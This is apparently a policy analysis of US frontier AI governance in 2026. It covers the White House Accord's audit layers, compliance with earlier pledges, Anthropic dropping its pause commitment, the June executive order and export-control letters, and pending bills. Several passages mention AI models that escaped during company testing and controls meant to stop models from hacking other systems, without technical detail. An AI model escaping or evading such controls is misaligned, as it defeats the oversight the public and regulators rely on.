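On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord followed the test escapes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

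The text fits on one page. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't
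3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

An auditor under the Accord would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The auditor would also report to the company's board. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Congress faced a similar problem with company accounts after the Enron scandal, and in 2002 created a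 board to inspect the auditors.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists three steps due by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promise about boards is weaker than the rest because each company only "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

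Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

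| Pledge | Large American developers that joined | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Information about dangers, which the companies select |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The same seven and xAI | More detail than the public, with exceptions for sensitive information |
| Testing agreements, August 2024 and May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, then Google, Microsoft and xAI | Access to models before release |
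| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No reports |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the ten | Shared alerts about serious incidents |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic joined all five.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

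The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged under 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this promise, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both for their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not count testimony to Congress or membership of the institute's public consortium, because they wanted evidence that a company had shared non-public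 information.

The scores could be too low, because a company might protect its weights well and sensibly not disclose how. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave many companies full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though those companies made no models that produce either. They also gave credit for one helpful step when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

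The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%. If each had passed a random half of the items, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. Disagreeing on 24% is a lot for yes-or-no questions about published documents, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to "advance privacy" with no exact requirements.

The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. OpenAI would probably have red-teamed its models without pledging to at the White House. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored well because the commitments already suited the way they worked.

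Later evidence is patchier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was hard to settle because the commitments included public transparency but no deadline for it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

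Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the May 2025 version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), the company still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

A footnote contained an exception. Williams and Freund recount that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

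On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that the risk to society depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These measures include security good enough to stop well-resourced thieves, such as hostile governments, from stealing a model.

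Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It added a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund give another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a danger threshold could force a costly pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to admit that a model had reached one.

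Critics felt misled by the change. One commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite. The commenter recalled staff saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had also written about escape clauses years earlier.

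The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than break them silently. Williams and Freund came to a similar view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they feared that if it kept the promise in its policy, it would use the exception and play down the risk to justify it.

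Their argument is a good defence of how Anthropic made the change, but not of the original promise as a safeguard. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the commitment before ever having to keep it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the pledge Anthropic signed at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its own threshold. That pledge did not mention competitors. Anthropic kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

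### Pledges after January 2025

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments formally remained in place after Biden's order ended. But their evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't show whether companies continued to keep the commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but there was little sign of the White House doing so after January 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a reference to the commitments from its website. After people noticed, it said it still stood by them.

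The testing agreements survived in practice. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them. Both sides had reason to continue, since the company got expert testing and the government got an early look at new models. The government also still had an office responsible for the testing.

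Many of the Seoul frameworks survived instead because California and the EU turned much of what companies had promised there into law. A developer that stopped writing safety frameworks would soon have had to start again. In both cases, someone other than the president wanted the practice to continue. The 2023 promises to share information about dangers with the government had no comparable support once the White House lost interest, except where a testing agreement covered them.

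### What "morally binding" means in law

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. American courts have long distinguished moral obligations from legal ones. In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), a man promised to pay a stranger who had already nursed his dying adult son, then refused. The Massachusetts court thought he ought to pay but would not make him, because the stranger had given nothing in exchange for the promise. The companies that signed the Accord likewise received nothing in exchange that a court would recognise as a bargain. Trump's signature adds no legal force, because the Accord does not rely on any constitutional or statutory power.

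Courts sometimes enforce a promise that wasn't part of a bargain if somebody reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. An employee who had turned down another job because of Anthropic's pause commitment might try this argument. But the company had always said it would revise the policy, and the employee would have to show a loss that a court could measure.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. According to The News International, safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. A few of these laws can still make it expensive for a company to break a promise while claiming to keep it.

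Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 it charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its future conduct and paid no fine, so a company may pay very little for a first broken promise. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, after the commission found that it had broken the order.

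It is less clear that someone choosing a chatbot cares about the developer's safety audits. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that the state's false-advertising law could apply to Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though those conditions also had nothing to do with how well the shoes worked. State attorneys general can bring such cases whoever is president.

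**Securities law.** Investors can sue over false statements that matter to a company's value, but courts usually dismiss claims about vague ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he promoted, because the code expressed aspirations. A suit over "We take safety seriously" would probably fail for the same reason. A company that falsely said it had hired an external auditor would be in more trouble, because that is a factual claim.

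The risk is greatest when a company first sells shares to the public, because it is then liable for material errors in its registration statement even if nobody meant to deceive. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect the company from investors who later complain that they didn't know about the risks. The warning would protect Anthropic less if the prospectus also described safeguards the company did not have.

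**Directors' duties.** The fourth layer of the Accord may matter more in court than its drafters expected. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors in 2019 because they apparently had no system for hearing about food safety. A board committee that receives AI audit reports has such a system, but if it ignores a bad report, shareholders can use the report as evidence against the directors. These cases are still hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

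A company could make a pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract with customers, insurers or the government. The testing agreements come closest to this, but Wang and colleagues describe the 2024 ones as memoranda of understanding, which usually let either side withdraw.

**State law.** California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, is the strongest of these routes, but it does not automatically make every safety policy legally binding. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so it could drop the pause promise from its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document that California enforces. Other developers can likewise put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. However, the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could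 cover a voluntary policy too.

Reputation has restrained companies less than its defenders hoped. Anthropic lost the trust of some safety researchers in February 2026, but seven months later its prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

### Pledges as a substitute for reporting

The best thing about pledges is how quickly companies can make them. The Accord followed the July escapes by about two months, while BIS took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. Companies can also try out a method before anyone knows enough to legislate, and correct it when it works badly. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and has revised it repeatedly, partly because its early plans for more dangerous models proved too rigid.

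Pledges can also serve as drafts for later law. Williams and Freund trace SB 53, the RAISE Act and parts of the EU's rules back to company frameworks. Legislators found it easier to require what leading companies were already doing. The Accord could likewise serve as a draft for laws on external audits. The News International reports that California passed a law on audit standards in September, before the executives signed the Accord.

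The pledges fall well short of replacing Biden's reporting duty. None of the published texts requires a company to tell the government how much compute it is using, when it will start a large training run or where its clusters are. Only two of 16 companies could show that they had shared non-public information with the government by the end of 2024. More developers now have testing agreements, but CAISI learns about a model when the company chooses to hand it over, which may be long after training began.

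Companies also choose which pledges to join. Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the Accord, and Google and Meta are not part of the Paris Call. A compute threshold in a statute would apply to all of these companies and to any new developer that had not been invited to join a pledge.

The harder problem, which Anthropic gave as its reason for leaving, is that a careful company that keeps a burdensome promise may lose ground to one that never made it. The most valuable promises are therefore the hardest for a company to keep alone. Anthropic accepts in its policy that regulating all the relevant developers would probably work best. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for such regulation. A reporting duty is one of the easier places to start, because filling in a form takes a frontier developer very little work and its competitors would have to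 do the same.

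## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites frontier AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but does not require them to report anything. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export-control statute to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline.

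### From Mythos to the cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls it the first model to set off a panic, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it by early May. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the danger. Officials were then considering having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

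The resulting draft order was mostly about defending the government's own computers. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version in which developers could volunteer their models for government review before release. The review could last up to 90 days. Trump invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign the order on 21 May, then called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington.

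Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would lead to licensing. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Other supporters wanted him to go further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him days earlier to make testing mandatory.

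The 90-day window also had a practical problem, because reviews would have overlapped. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, officials would have had about six models under review at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day window.

Trump approved the order on the night of 1 June, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window, according to UGA AgTech Data's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

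### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead. The standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only has to be consulted.

Under section 3(a), they must develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, and under section 3(b) "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators assume that the director both sets the threshold and applies it, which is the natural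 way to run a classified test.

Under section 3(b), officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure

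The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause doesn't mention reporting, so a president could order developers to report their training runs without contradicting it. It also rules out only section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce soon relied on one of those laws.

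### The two orders compared

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^23 for mainly biological data, or a large cluster | Classified test of cyber capability |
| Duty on developers | Report to the government | None |
| Information obtained | Training plans, security measures, ownership of weights, red-team results, cluster locations | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
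| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Before release to trusted partners |
| Agency in charge | Commerce Department | NSA for the threshold; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the framework |
| Publicity | Public thresholds, confidential reports | Classified threshold; no requirement to publish the framework |
| Legal authority cited for the programme | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
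| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None |

Trump's order lets officials test a model themselves, which is more useful than reading the developer's report on its own tests. A capability test also doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute.

But the government learns about a model much later than it would have under Biden's reporting duty, which covered planned training runs. That duty would probably have applied to Mythos, since Epoch AI thought an earlier Anthropic model was above the threshold. Commerce would have known that a large run was coming, but not how good the resulting model would be at hacking.

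Trump's order is also narrower. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The 30-day period comes before release, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer keeps for internal use.

### The export-control letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, models it had released days earlier. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026).

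Official records confirm the episode. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about the licence requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later answered questions about it at a House hearing.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards, and that the administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit to make the government publish its rules for AI. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

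The requirement applied even inside the United States, because letting a foreign national see controlled technology there counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore needed a licence for some of its own employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell an individual company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

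The law firm found several things new about this use of the powers:

- Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only model weights.
- BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Anthropic's customers used the models in just that way.
- The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for all foreigners.

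Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that they said the statute required. Kessler told the House that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

Even with these doubts, export law gave the executive a far stronger tool than the Defense Production Act's reporting power. The letter took two products off the market within hours. BIS can act under export law without notice and comment, and it doesn't have to publish a letter to one company in the Federal Register. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

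Lutnick reversed the restrictions just as easily. On 26 June he let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, after 18 days, he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

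An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Once Lutnick withdrew the requirement, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. That makes an early ruling on the letter's legality unlikely, and Commerce could impose a similar requirement again. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to control, so that every developer could tell which models were covered.

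### How voluntary the review is

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to The Journal. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

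The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is generally aligned with Democrats, also says the letter contradicted Trump's order. That is legally doubtful, since Commerce claimed its authority from the export statute and not from section 3. But the criticism is hard to dismiss in practice, because Anthropic promised to cooperate while it needed the government's permission to restore its products, and OpenAI had no reason to expect gentler treatment from Commerce.

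### What is known about the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration would not "broadcast" material to the world just because it was unclassified.

White House staff went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources briefed on those meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Several officials share the review, and during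 the 30 days the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing at that stage is more realistic, because the government sees roughly what customers will get, but it leaves little time to act on the results. The review would probably not have caught the models that escaped from OpenAI in July, because they were still in internal testing.

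The framework excludes open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. The same week, Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

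The review of OpenAI's Astra is the only one under the finished framework that a developer has publicly described. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He did not say what officials had found or whether OpenAI had changed anything in response.

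According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. If so, the public would learn less from the new programme than from the testing it was built on.

### The fight over publication

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy had asked for it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government released 132 pages within two weeks, but that they disclosed very little.

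On 30 October the government refused to release 30 further records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three of the Act's exemptions for withholding it, including the one for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's defence in August of keeping the framework private, which referred to unclassified material. Some passages may be classified, but the government said it could not release even part of any of the records.

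Protect Democracy says the government has never named a statute that authorises the framework. A purely voluntary programme may not need one, since officials can test a model that a company offers without having the power to demand access. The legal question becomes serious if the government treats companies worse for refusing.

### The case for and against the design

Classifying the benchmark is easy to defend. A detailed test of whether a model can break into computers could help attackers, and developers who knew the exact questions could train their models to do badly on them. Protect Democracy accepts this and says it is asking for the procedure, the terms of participation and the criteria for choosing partners, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

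The case for secrecy is much weaker for the choice of trusted partners. These partners can use a powerful model to fix their software before competitors get access to the model, so officials who choose them in private can do favours or punish enemies. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favours large developers, which have seen the rules that smaller ones must guess. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

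The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It proposes having research centres that already do classified work for the Pentagon check the assessments, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both ideas would leave the benchmark classified. The extra check would take some of the 30 days, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

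Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for a voluntary design before Trump signed the order. They thought giving the government early access was worth the drawbacks, including delays for participating companies and the risk of officials picking winners. They argued that without a settled process, the government would get access through private deals and would overreact when a dangerous model appeared. Commerce's letter of 12 June bears out much of that warning. Trump had signed the order by then, but officials had not yet written the framework, so there was still no settled process.

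The White House has defended the order mainly as a limited measure. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on the day of the signing, according to Fortune (2026). That statement fairly describes the order's text, but it described the government's conduct less accurately by the end of June, when two leading developers had needed government approval to offer their newest models widely.

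### What a new president could undo in January 2029

A president could revoke Executive Order 14409 on taking office. The order imposes no legal duties on companies, but revoking it would end agencies' instructions to run the benchmark and the review. To avoid announcing a change, a president could instead keep the order and have the NSA raise the threshold until no model met it. With a classified threshold, hardly anyone outside the government and the companies would know.

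Revoking the order would leave much in place. The NSA would still have the tests it had built and whatever it had learned about the models. CAISI's testing agreements do not depend on the order. Developers might also keep offering the government early access, either because it could help them find flaws or because they were afraid to offend it.

The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in July under section 2 of the order. It depends partly on Congress, because companies that share information through it rely on protection from lawsuits under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Senate voted in August to extend it to 11 December, according to Protect Democracy. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. A lapse in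 the statute could therefore damage GOLD EAGLE more than a new president revoking the order.

The new president would also inherit the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. Revoking Trump's order would not affect the power that Lutnick claimed under the Act, and a promise not to use that power would not be legally binding. Unless Congress or a court had narrowed the power by then, the Commerce Secretary could send another developer a similar letter on the new administration's first day.

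A successor of either party might well keep the order. Thrower's work on executive orders suggests that presidents tend to keep those that increase their own influence, and early access to the most capable models does so without a vote in Congress. To get regular notice of large training runs, however, the new president would still need a reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act or a new statute.

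## The bills before Congress and what would make a federal duty last

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to report to the federal government. Members had proposed several such bills, most of which would also let the government block a dangerous model.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The first full bill began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and cybersecurity. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that in July the sponsors kept the frontier provisions and dropped most of the rest. They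 introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

The threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the same as California's: more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own fine-tuning. (The bill actually prints "10✖26", which is 260. A court would presumably work out what Congress meant, but somebody should fix it.) Developers owe more as they grow:

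| Tier | Test | Main duties | When they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | On enactment for public reports; when Commerce opens a reporting channel for incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and registration | A year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later |
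| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation | A year after Commerce licenses the first organisation able to take the work, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would stay in the bottom tier, because the upper two tiers require both revenue and spending.

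Incidents include the theft of model weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. This definition covers model escapes like OpenAI's in July more clearly than California's SB 53 does. Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the bill doesn't require any developer to report its training plans, the compute it used or the location of its clusters.

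A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so ignoring one duty for 30 days could cost $30 million.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. This power would be the government's "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of such a risk. Commerce could defend another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June only by showing that it sent the letter for a different reason.

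H.R. 9925 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill doesn't define "new". SB 53 might survive if the word means new since the bill's enactment, but it would lose most of its force if the word means anything a state requires beyond federal law.

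### Other proposals

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026. The framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. It offered recommendations but no bill text, and it proposed no compute threshold or reporting duty.

Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place AI companies under a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models.

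Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with Commerce and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to convince a court first. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

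Three stronger proposals followed in November and December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

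The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also include incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the sponsors' press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

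Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Main duties | Power to block a model | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | The Trump administration | None on reporting | None | Overrides laws on AI development | Recommendations to Congress |
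| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Public reports, incident reports, outside audits | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides obligations in three areas | Referred to committee |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Senate negotiators | Duty of care | Federal government | Overrides state AI laws | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Anthropic; no sponsor named | Periodic outside evaluation | Federal government, with a court's agreement | Overrides some laws | Anthropic is revising it |
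| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, government testing | Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger laws | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Schiff (D) | Approval before release, outside verification | Regulator can refuse approval | Keeps stronger laws | Introduced |
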